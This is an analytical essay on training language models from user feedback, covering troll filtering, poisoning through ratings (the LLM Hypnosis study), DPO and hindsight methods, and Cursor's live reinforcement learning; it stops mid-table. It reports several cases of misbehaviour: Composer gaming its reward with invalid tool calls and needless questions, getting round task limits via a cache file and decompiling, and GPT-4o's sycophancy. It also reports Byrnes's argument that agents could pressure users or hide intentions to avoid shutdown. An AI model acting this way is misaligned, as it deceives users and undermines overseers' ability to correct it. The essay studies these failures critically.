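Putting the same questions to Tay from new accounts before and after the attack could have settled the matter, but Microsoft never published such a comparison. It also didn't disclose how Tay updated itself, whether one user's messages could affect its replies to another, or how many of the 96,000 tweets were offensive. The public mainly saw screenshots, and people tend to share the most offensive ones.

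Tay is weak evidence about whether a system can learn values from its users. Even if it absorbed some of the trolls' language, copying how people talk is different from working out what they care about. The case is much better evidence that strangers will abuse a chatbot if they can make it say what they want in public. Xiaoice's quieter history suggests that abuse also depends on the audience.

### BlenderBot 3

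Meta opened its research chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022, saying it aimed to learn from the public. Users could rate each message thumbs-up or thumbs-down and give a reason for a thumbs-down. They also had to agree not to provoke the chatbot into making offensive statements.

Within days of BlenderBot 3's release, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that the chatbot had claimed Donald Trump was still president and had repeated antisemitic stereotypes. Meta replied in an update to *BlenderBot 3* (Meta AI, 2022) that users had flagged only 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate. That is still about 290 messages, and only a quarter of the participants gave any feedback.

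These replies looked like Tay's, but hostile users can't have trained them into the model. According to the technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta didn't update the model while it was talking to people. The replies must have come from its earlier training, from its web searches, or from what users said in the same conversation.

Meta planned to train later versions on the conversations, so it needed to know whose feedback to trust. Paid reviewers judged 31% of users' messages to be poor. They judged 42% of those poor messages, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. Users who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more.

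### Telling helpers from trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) build on that last observation in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They wanted to train a model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones when some of the people labelling them lie. They called honest users helpers and hostile ones trolls. In the main test, they simulated about 20 users with 200 labelled messages in total. Half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

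To find the false labels, the researchers divided the messages into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and had it predict the labels in the part it hadn't seen. They treated a user's label as suspicious if it disagreed with the prediction. They could then drop the suspicious labels, every user who had too many of them, or both.

They also tried a softer version that gives each label a trust score:

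$$s=\alpha f+(1-\alpha)g$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, $g$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other labels, and $\alpha$ sets how much the label itself counts. Suppose $\alpha=0.5$ and the system drops any label that scores below 0.5. Two users mark the same dark joke as safe, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.4. If the first user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.65 and the system keeps the label. If the second user's other labels average 0.3, the score is 0.35 and the system drops it.

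The table shows how often the final model was wrong. The last column is for "gaslight" trolls, who send only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and label them all safe.

| Method | No trolls | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
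| Trust score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of trolls' false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, dropping both removes most of the damage, but only 54% of the data it dropped should have been dropped, so a lot of sound data was lost too. Against gaslight trolls, all four methods did worse than no screening. The model that checks the labels was never trained on hard unsafe messages with the right label, so its predictions probably match the trolls' labels and contradict some of the helpers' labels.

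The check also relies on most labels being true. If half the users are trolls who lie 80% of the time, 40% of the labels are false. At that rate, if trolls made up more than 62.5% of users, most labels would be false and the model would start to agree with the trolls.

### How much screening helped in practice

In 2023 Meta's researchers trained an improved version, BlenderBot 3x, on the public conversations. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, estimate that about 30% of users were hostile or abusive. Yet when they removed suspicious users from the feedback, the accuracy of their reward model rose only from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model that they trained on paid reviewers' ratings reached 88.8% with about a quarter as many ratings. (The test favoured the reviewers, since its answers came from paid reviewers too.)

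One reason for the small gain may be that abusive users often gave honest feedback. In hostile conversations, reviewers approved of 81% of the chatbot messages that users had liked, 77% of those without feedback, and 36% of those that users had marked as off topic. In ordinary conversations the figures were 92%, 85% and 39%. A user can insult a chatbot and still be right that it went off topic. People are often ruder to software than to each other, so a company that ignored every rude user would also lose their corrections.

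Reviewers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, up from 85.3% for the original. Xu and colleagues made several changes at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the screening.

They also noticed much less hostility during a small advertising trial before the public launch. After the press coverage, people arrived wanting to talk about divisive politics and Meta itself. A filter tuned in a quiet month may therefore work poorly when the chatbot is in the news.

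### Whether a few users can change a shared model

All this assumes that false feedback from a few people could matter among millions of ratings. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLM Hypnosis* whether someone with only an ordinary user's access could change a model for everybody through ratings alone. They trained small open models on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them hostile. Afterwards, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%.

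The effect was much weaker when the researchers asked open questions, as real users do. The model mostly returned to its old answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them hostile, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception. After only 200 hostile ratings, the model wrote the flaw into 60% of its solutions.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to add a new fact. If so, users could corrupt a model's values more easily than its factual knowledge, since any model trained on internet text can already be cruel or dishonest. This experiment did not test that.

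The most worrying result is that success depended mainly on the number of hostile ratings and much less on their share of the total. In the multiple-choice test on financial news, 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a 73% success rate. Hillel and colleagues attribute this to the hostile ratings all pushing the model the same way on one subject, while the ordinary ratings are about other things and don't counteract them.

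If the same held for a large commercial model, having a billion users would offer little protection. But the experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots, and did not include any company's private safeguards. With a second common training method, the false claims appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. This looks much weaker than the main results, though Hillel and colleagues call it comparable.

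### Counting votes

The simplest defence is to limit how much each account can contribute. Suppose a chatbot sometimes uses a demeaning nickname for refugees. A thousand users each vote once against it, and 50 hostile accounts each vote 40 times for it. The net total is $50\times 40-1000=+1000$, in favour of the nickname. With one vote per account, the total is $50-1000=-950$, against it.

The limit doesn't have to be one. If each account can cast up to $c$ votes, the total is

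$$T(c)=50\min(40,c)-1000$$

which is negative for any limit below 20. A company could let people vote ten times, which lets them show that they care about something, and the nickname would still lose by 500. Training doesn't literally add up votes, but engineers can limit how many ratings they take from each account, or give each rating from a busy account less weight.

Limiting how many votes each account can cast makes an attack harder but not impossible. Attackers who can vote 40 times per account need only 26 accounts to outvote a thousand users who vote once each, but they need 1,001 if every account gets one vote. How much the limit helps depends on how hard it is to open an account, and a service that requires no account can hardly enforce one. The limit also restricts honest users, such as a nurse who corrects 40 medical answers a month and has more to teach than someone who clicks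 once.

The defenders have another advantage in this example, because a thousand people had seen the nickname and objected. If the subject is obscure, nobody else votes, and the 50 accounts win 50 to 0 even with one vote each. No limit per account can make up for the lack of opposing votes. Hillel and colleagues describe a similar situation.

### Other defences and their costs

Trust scores could help because they can be used even when no one else has voted on the same subject. If new accounts count for a tenth of a vote, attackers need ten times as many accounts. But honest newcomers also count for a tenth, and a patient troll can first earn trust on harmless subjects. Trust scores also tend to fall for users who are right where the model is wrong. In the version by Ju and colleagues, a label loses trust when it conflicts with the model's judgment. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that users'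 complaints can point to errors that a model misses, so this kind of filter may discard those complaints.

A company can also choose to train on a lesson only when people who usually disagree with each other support it. Fifty accounts that always vote together would then count for little more than one. But almost every chatbot answer is unique, so most get one rating at best. The company would need some way to identify and group similar answers before it could look for agreement.

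Content filters check what users teach rather than who the users are. BlenderBot 3 had a trained safety filter and a list of suspect words, and it changed the subject if either flagged a message. Such filters catch slurs but miss a plausible false report about the stock market. They can also miss malicious feedback that looks polite, such as a thumbs-up for complying with an improper request. And they may block people with good reason to use offensive words, such as someone describing the abuse she received.

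Filters need updating as well. When Xu and colleagues retrained theirs on real conversations, its score for spotting unsafe messages in such conversations rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. The old score was bound to be low because the filter had been running during those conversations, so the unsafe replies left in the data were the ones it had missed. Retraining also lowered the filter's score from 86 to 79 on a set of difficult messages that paid workers had written.

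Too much caution can make a chatbot worse at harmless conversation. Xu and colleagues taught one small model to answer unsafe messages with a fixed line about a sensitive subject. The model was safe at least 99.4% of the time, but it used the line so often in harmless conversations that the share of its replies the reward model rated as good fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. They restored the share to 90.4%, with no real loss of safety, by varying the line and also training the model on when not to use it.

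Delaying updates gives staff time to notice that 50 accounts have suddenly focused on one phrase, and to test the new model before anyone uses it. But it also delays honest corrections, so a dangerous error in a medical answer might remain for weeks. The tests also have to cover whatever the attackers targeted. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed after the attack, so a company that relied on such a test would have missed it.

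A company can also give ratings less influence. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, uses predicted thumbs-ups only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. It avoids training on them directly, for reasons unrelated to hostile users. This approach reduces every user's influence, including that of people with something important to teach.

### When an honest minority looks like an attack

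Suppose the chatbot calls deaf people "hearing-impaired", and a thousand hearing users have given a thumbs-up to answers with the phrase. Someone in an association of Deaf people posts about it. Within a day, 50 members give those answers a thumbs-down because they find the phrase insulting.

With one vote per account, the phrase wins by 950 votes. In the record, 50 accounts arrived together from the same link, voted the same way on one subject, and disagreed with both the majority and the model. The hostile accounts in the earlier example would leave much the same record. A trust score might also discount the members' later feedback on other subjects. The chatbot would then keep insulting the people it describes with the phrase, even though the defence had worked as designed.

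The two groups differ mostly in ways the votes don't record. The members could explain what is wrong with the phrase and suggest a better one, and they are the people it describes. A company could therefore have human reviewers examine sudden bursts of feedback before discarding them, and ask some of the voters for their reasons. However, reviewers are slow and expensive, and trolls can invent reasons or claim to be deaf. Checking such claims would require collecting sensitive health information. The reviewers would also have to decide which requests are harmful, so their own values would influence the training.

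Changing the voting rule doesn't solve this problem. If a company dropped any phrase that a small group strongly objected to, the Deaf users would get their way, but so would any 50 trolls who wanted a word removed. Making it easier for a small group to remove a phrase than to add one seems reasonable, since a chatbot can usually say the same thing another way. But a hostile group could abuse that rule too, by objecting to the name a minority uses for itself.

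## Updating the model from what users say and do

Once a company has decided which feedback to trust, it still has to use that feedback to change the model's weights. A complaint like "shorter, and stop grovelling" is hard to use because training usually needs either a score or a pair of answers with one marked as better. Researchers have developed two promising ways to turn old chat logs into usable training data. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, went further and updated a model several times a day using its users' reactions.

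### Rewriting the answer and describing the user

Jin and colleagues start with the WildChat messages they had classified as re-attempts with feedback. They have a language model rewrite the earlier answer based on what the user said next. They instruct the model not to make the answer much longer unless the user asked for that, not to mention the feedback, and to follow safety guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise". They then pair the old answer with the rewrite for training, treating the rewrite as the better one.

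In Marta's case, the worse answer would be the long draft, which might open "We are so deeply sorry". The better one would be a new, shorter draft that the model writes, not the curt reply she posted. Her thumbs-up on that reply wouldn't be used.

Each pair also comes with a persona, a list of up to five points about how the user likes the assistant to respond. A language model writes the list from the user's past messages, and the training prompt includes it. Marta's might be "prefers short replies, dislikes effusive apologies". The model can then learn to write short replies for people who fit that description without writing them for everyone. This seems a sensible way to keep one vegan's correction to a pasta recipe from changing the recipes other users get.

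Many requests draw no complaint. For each of these, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model scores them with the persona as part of its input. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become the pair. Marta's original request could go through this process too, but she would never see the drafts, and the reward model would be predicting her reaction from five short points.

### The training objective

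Jin and colleagues train on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, a common technique that adjusts a model's weights so that the better answer in each pair becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The starting point is how much training has raised the probability of an answer $y$, on a log scale:

$$g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,p)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,p)$$

Training then tries to make this number as small as possible:

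$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y^{+})-g(y^{-})]\big)\Big]$$

The paper omits the minus sign, which would make this a quantity to maximize. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over all users and their training examples. Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $p$ is the persona, $y^{+}$ is the better answer and $y^{-}$ is the worse one. The model under training, with weights $\theta$, gives an answer the probability $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen copy from before training gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how much a given change in the probabilities counts.

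At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so $g$ is 0 for both answers, $\sigma$ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the model three times as likely as the copy to write Marta's short draft, and a third as likely to write the long one. With $\beta=1$, the inner bracket is $\log 3+\log 3\approx 2.2$, $\sigma$ gives 0.9, and the loss falls to 0.11.

Apart from the persona, this is the noisy-choice formula for two options, with $g$ as the utility of an answer. The loss therefore also assumes that people's mistakes are random. If Marta reliably prefers harsh drafts late at night, training on her messages treats harshness as what she wants.

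### How much the users contributed

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Training with persona-based rewards raised its length-adjusted win rate from 20.9% to 77.9%, but the same training with rewards that ignored the user raised it almost as much, to 77.0%.

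| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Fits the persona better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 21.3 | 39.8% |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 34.7% | 50.0 | 54.6% |
| Rewrites with the user's feedback | 35.2% | 51.2 | 62.5% |
| Rewards that ignore the user | 77.0% | 64.4 | 54.2% |
| Rewards based on the persona | 77.9% | 64.3 | 62.3% |

Arena-Hard is a second general test. For the last column, the trained model was given the user's persona in its prompt. The column shows how often OpenAI's o3 model judged that the trained model's answer suited that persona better than ChatGPT's original answer did.

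On the two general tests, user information added about one point at most, so nearly all of the headline gain came from other parts of the training. It added about eight points on fit with the persona, a real difference, but that test is rather circular because one language model wrote the persona and another judged the fit. The WildChat users never saw the new answers. In a study with ten human participants, the two trained models beat the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. Those results also don't separate the effect of user information from that of training in general.

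Filtering also mattered, since training on unfiltered rewrites gained only 2.5 points in the test based on WildChat users, compared with 23.4 with filters. One filter drops any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original. Others drop pairs where the original answer is short or scores far below the rewrite, because Jin and colleagues take both as signs of an unclear request. The minimum length is 1,878. If that is in characters, it is about 300 words, so the filters would probably discard Marta's pair.

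Another problem with the data is that users' complaints refer to answers that are no longer there. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from Llama. A user who complained that an essay was too short meant ChatGPT's essay, and Llama's might have been long enough.

In a separate experiment with simulated users, rewriting raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems, in which human annotators had already checked every step, and generated complaints such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The result suggests that a model can learn from feedback that identifies its mistake without giving the right answer. But people who ask a chatbot for help because they can't solve a problem will seldom be able to point to the faulty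 step.

### Training towards hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use a model with the user's complaint in its prompt to teach the same model without it. The first can teach the second because a chatbot usually does better once it has seen the complaint. The method uses no rewrites, personas or reward models.

The method takes a conversation $x$ that ends in a request, the model's answer $y$ and the user's next message $o$. It adds $o$ to the prompt, with a note that this is a future user message which should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. Instead, the program measures how probable each token of the old answer is (a token is a word or part of one), once with the future message in the prompt and once without. Call the probability of the $i$-th token $h_i$ with the future message and $b_i$ without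 it. On a log scale, the difference is

$$A_i=\log h_i-\log b_i$$

Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model gives the word "deeply" in Marta's first draft a probability of 0.30 without her complaint and 0.03 with it. Then $A=\log 0.1\approx-2.3$, and training strongly pushes the word's probability down. If the probability of "cold", in "your soup was cold", goes from 0.60 to 0.66, then $A\approx 0.1$ and training barely changes it.

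In an example from the paper, a user asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that he said YES or NO only. The method then penalises the extra words. When the next message had nothing to do with the answer, such as an arithmetic question after a draft email, the differences were close to zero. This is useful because many messages in real chats change the subject.

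The full objective compares all the tokens the model might have produced at each point:

$$L=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they match. The dot stands for every possible next token, and $y_{<i}$ for the part of the answer before it. The bar means that the hindsight probabilities are a fixed target, so training changes only the ordinary ones. In their experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues used a simpler version that relies only on $A_i$.

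Marta's conversation would give the three kinds of training rather different data:

| Method | Training example | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Her request and persona, the long draft, a new short draft | Favours the short draft over the long one |
| Persona-based rewards | Her request and persona, the best and worst of 64 new drafts | Favours the draft the reward model liked best |
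| Hindsight | Her request, the long draft, "shorter, and stop grovelling" | Raises or lowers each word of the long draft |

The curt draft produces no hindsight data, because Marta sent no message after it.

The teacher is the same model with one extra message, so it can only pass on its own interpretation of that message. If it takes "stop grovelling" to mean that the café should admit nothing, training will also make the admission about the soup less likely. Having a model rewrite its own answers has the same weakness.

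### Results from 14,000 conversations

For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they seemed to contain feedback. These gave about 50,000 examples, each with a request, an answer and the user's next message. They also tried 14,000 conversations chosen at random. The scores are for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba.

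| Test | Before training | Selected chats | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains from the selected chats are small but consistent. A smaller Qwen model gained more on general requests (from 37.9 to 46.1) but lost 1.2 points on maths and coding. Its score on general requests fell to 18.9 when the researchers trained it only to imitate the answers in the logs, which came from older models and had displeased many users. The improvement therefore can't have come from copying those answers.

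It is less certain that the improvement came from what the users wrote, because adding any extra text to the prompt might change the probabilities in a helpful way. The researchers did not test this by swapping the follow-up messages between conversations and training again. However, the weaker results from random chats suggest that the content of the messages matters.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. In a test, another language model played a user who wanted concise, casual answers for beginners. It also judged the answers, with instructions to consider style and ignore factual correctness. It chose the adapted model's answers over the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes after 250 exchanges, the adapted model soon adjusted to the new ones.

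Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises a hidden reward $r$ that the user assigns to each answer. They assume that people are more likely to send replies that bring them more reward, and that the model takes account of a reply exactly as probability theory requires. Averaged over the user's possible replies, the difference in log-probability for a whole answer is then

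$$r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$$

where $Z$ is the average of $\exp(r(x,y,o))$ over the replies one would expect before seeing the answer. They treat $\log Z$ as a mere normalisation term, but it varies from answer to answer, so raising the whole expression isn't the same as raising $r$.

For example, suppose the user has two possible replies, equally likely beforehand. Answer A is worth 3 to her whichever reply she sends, so $r$ and $\log Z$ are both 3 and the difference is 0. Answer B is worth 1 with one reply and −1 with the other, so $r$ is about 0.76, $\log Z$ is about 0.43, and the difference is about 0.33. The method would favour B although A is worth far more to her. In this model of the user, the difference measures how much an answer changes what she is likely to say next. The case for the method therefore has to rest on the experiments.

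Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish well-meant messages from hostile ones. A company could add principles to the hindsight prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback, but the researchers didn't test this.

Cursor already uses a very similar technique commercially. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint, such as a list of available tools, at the point where the company's coding model went wrong, and training the model towards what it would have done with the hint. Cursor creates these hints itself, so the company decides what the model should have done differently.

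### Learning from users several times a day

Both chat methods used fixed collections of old conversations. Cursor trains on what its current users do, and it began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit as she types. She accepts a suggestion by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

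$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so it pays to show one only when $p$ is above 25%. Programmers' behaviour determines $p$, but the company chose the 25%, and with it how much distraction a useful suggestion is worth.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$), so the reduction was mostly in suggestions they would have rejected.

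The mathematics of this kind of training assumes that users are reacting to the current model's behaviour, so each update makes the old reactions out of date. Cursor therefore released each new version to users and collected their reactions before the next update. Each round of release and collection took one and a half to two hours.

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in each cycle Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, and adjusts the weights. It then runs its own tests and releases the new version if it finds no serious decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

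In Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. These results come from people doing real work, which makes them more convincing than results from simulated users. But Cursor doesn't give the underlying rates, the number of users or the margins of error. The delay before a response also fell by 10.3%, so users may have complained less simply because they waited less.

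The five-hour cycle applied to the version behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses a model for the user. In *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), a thread on Cursor's forum, a user suspected that constant retraining had made Composer 2 worse within days. The reply was that this model doesn't change from day to day. The poor session had involved a bug, some empty responses and a usage limit. A user in that position might well send an angry message, which a live training system could easily count against the model's last edit.

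Most of Composer's ability comes from sources other than what its users say and do. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks, with extra rewards and penalties that the developers added to shape coding style and communication. For example, the model is penalised for making a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

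Live training also produced reward hacking, in which the model increases its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided the negative reward that a failed attempt could earn. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

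In the other case, which involved clarifying questions, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if she removes it, while a question earns 0. Asking then earns more on average whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of being kept, even if the request was clear. Composer began editing less often, and Jackson and colleagues expected the rate to keep falling steeply. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, though they don't give the new formula. In the invented example, subtracting 0.2 for each question would lower the threshold from 50% to 40%.

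The company behind Tab had created the same incentive deliberately: showing nothing also earned 0, because the company wanted the model to hold back when unsure. The reward is the same whether the model is usefully holding back or avoiding work. Asking Marta whether the soup was really cold might have been the chatbot's most helpful response, but a reward that penalized every question would discourage it.

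### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users want their code to work and will object if it doesn't, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must make the model better.

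That last claim is true by definition, and it assumes that the reward already captures what users want, which is the hard part. In both of Cursor's cases, the reward failed to do so. The company noticed the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and doesn't explain how it found the broken calls. Users' reactions may have helped, but engineers still had to work out what was wrong and change the reward.

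Monitoring can catch cheating in simulations too. When Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on tasks that involved rebuilding deleted features, automated monitoring tools helped the company find that the model had recovered deleted code from a leftover cache file in one case and decompiled a program in another. This weakens the contrast between users who notice cheating and simulations where it goes undetected.

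The argument works best for failures that users notice quickly and dislike, such as code that crashes. Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security hole that nobody discovers for six months would count as a success because the edit stayed in the code. And if a hack pleases people, as GPT-4o's flattery did, their feedback reinforces it. Programmers are probably the group most likely to expose a cheating model, so Cursor's experience is a poor guide to a chatbot that advises people on family quarrels.

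### Whether the models learned values

These studies mostly measure how well a model follows instructions, solves problems and writes code that people keep. A model could improve on all of these measures without learning anything about what its users value, and learning a good deal about their values might not raise its score on a maths test by much.

Jin and colleagues' personas come closest to describing the person, but the prompt used to create them covers only how the user wants the assistant to respond. Some of the most frequent themes were expertise, amount of detail, tone and structure. Of 5,000 users, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious tone and 4.9% a casual one. A user might prefer a serious tone because she believes in treating people with respect, or just because she uses the chatbot for work.

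The hindsight method adapted impressively fast to a reversal of tastes, but that is weak evidence that it learns values, because it cannot tell a considered change of mind from a passing bad mood. If trained on Marta's chat, it would learn to grovel less. To show that it had also learned why, someone would have to test it on a new case, such as her letter to the unpaid supplier.

Following instructions has some moral weight, because an assistant that does what people ask leaves the choice to them. These methods seem reasonable for improving instruction-following, but they provide little evidence about other values.

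### Letting users adjust the reward itself

When Cursor's reward went wrong, engineers repaired it. David Silver and Richard Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) proposes using feedback from users to make some of these repairs. Silver and Sutton, both leading researchers in reinforcement learning, expect future AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions and much less from human text.

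Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where someone approves an answer before it has had any consequences. Marta's thumbs-up was a prejudgement, because she clicked before she posted the reply. They prefer what they call grounded rewards, which measure consequences, such as a student's exam results or a user's resting heart rate. People's own reports count if they describe a consequence, such as whether a cake tasted good. Marta's regret the next morning would also count, and would be much better evidence of her values than the click, if the company could learn of it.

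No single measurement would suit every user's goal, so they suggest a reward function that combines many measurements and changes with the user's feedback. They imagine a neural network for this, but a weighted sum shows the idea:

$$R=\sum_k w_k s_k$$

Each $s_k$ is a measured signal and each $w_k$ is its weight. Suppose someone asks an agent to improve her fitness, and the agent starts with a weight of 0.8 on steps taken and 0.2 on sleep. A hard training plan scores 0.9 for steps and 0.3 for sleep, so $R=0.78$. A gentler plan scores 0.6 for steps and 0.8 for sleep, so $R=0.64$, and the agent recommends the hard one. When she reports that she is exhausted, the system changes both weights to 0.5. The gentler plan now scores 0.70 and the hard one 0.60.

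Learning thus happens at two levels. At the lower level, the agent looks for behaviour that raises $R$, and at the upper level, the system adjusts $R$ to make the user more satisfied. Silver and Sutton argue that a small amount of human feedback could steer a lot of independent learning this way, and that people could often correct a bad reward function step by step before it did serious harm. They accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

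In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of very capable agents, thinks the plan would fail with such agents. He points out that each signal can be gamed. An agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or force her to exercise. If the reward includes her feedback, the agent could pressure her into giving good feedback. Byrnes calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit", because choosing among 100 signals doesn't help if every possible combination rewards something dangerous.

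Today's developers train a system, see what it does wrong and change the reward, much as Cursor did. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while, but he argues that an agent good enough at planning would treat the developers' corrections as another obstacle, and might hide its intentions until they could no longer switch it off.

He supports his claim that every combination is dangerous with examples and general reasoning about such agents, but he hasn't proved it. The claim also concerns future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He thinks today's language models are different because they take most of their behaviour from human writing, so his argument is no reason to think Composer is plotting against Cursor. How dangerous an agent is depends largely on whether it can influence the people or the process that would correct it. Composer found gaps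 in its reward, but nothing suggests that it could stop the engineers from closing them.

His objection to the two-level design is harder to avoid, even for modest systems. The upper level needs a measure of user satisfaction, and the agent can influence that measure as well as the lower-level signals. For example, a fitness app that compliments users just before asking how they feel about their progress could get better ratings without making anyone fitter.

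## Weighing approval against accuracy

For a few days in April 2025, ChatGPT praised almost anything its users typed. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes someone who begged it to stop after it wrote, "you just said something deep as hell without flinching." Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the model was "too sycophant-y and annoying". Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. OpenAI found that in this case it also included fuelling people's anger and urging them to act on impulse.

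OpenAI's first explanation of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It mentions thumbs ratings as one of the ways OpenAI ordinarily shapes its models. A longer post of 2 May describes them as an additional reward signal introduced with this update. These accounts could both be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but neither post clears this up. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that this use of the ratings seemed to be new, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years.

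The update combined the thumbs ratings with other changes, such as the one to memory, and each had looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI's early assessment is that each change may have contributed to the model's flattery once they were all in place. The thumbs ratings plausibly caused most of it, but OpenAI hasn't shown that they did. Neither post reports an experiment that removed one change at a time.

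### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it too. But some of the staff who chat with each new model to get a feel for it thought its behaviour was slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style, and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.

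OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and its written rules discourage such behavior. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company therefore had only a vague unease to weigh against good numbers. It relied on the numbers, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

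The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. The test relied on ratings and usage, which depend heavily on whether people like the model. OpenAI had also used approval to train the model, and a model that has learned to collect thumbs-ups will tend to collect them in the test as well.

### Where the order flips

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should quit his job to sell candles. The chatbot could honestly tell him that his plan doesn't cover the rent, or flatter him by praising his courage. The company behind the chatbot scores each answer as $R=(1-w)P+wA$, where $P$ is the primary signal, $A$ is approval, and $w$ is the weight given to approval.

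| Answer | $P$ | $A$ | $R$ at $w=0.2$ | $R$ at $w=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
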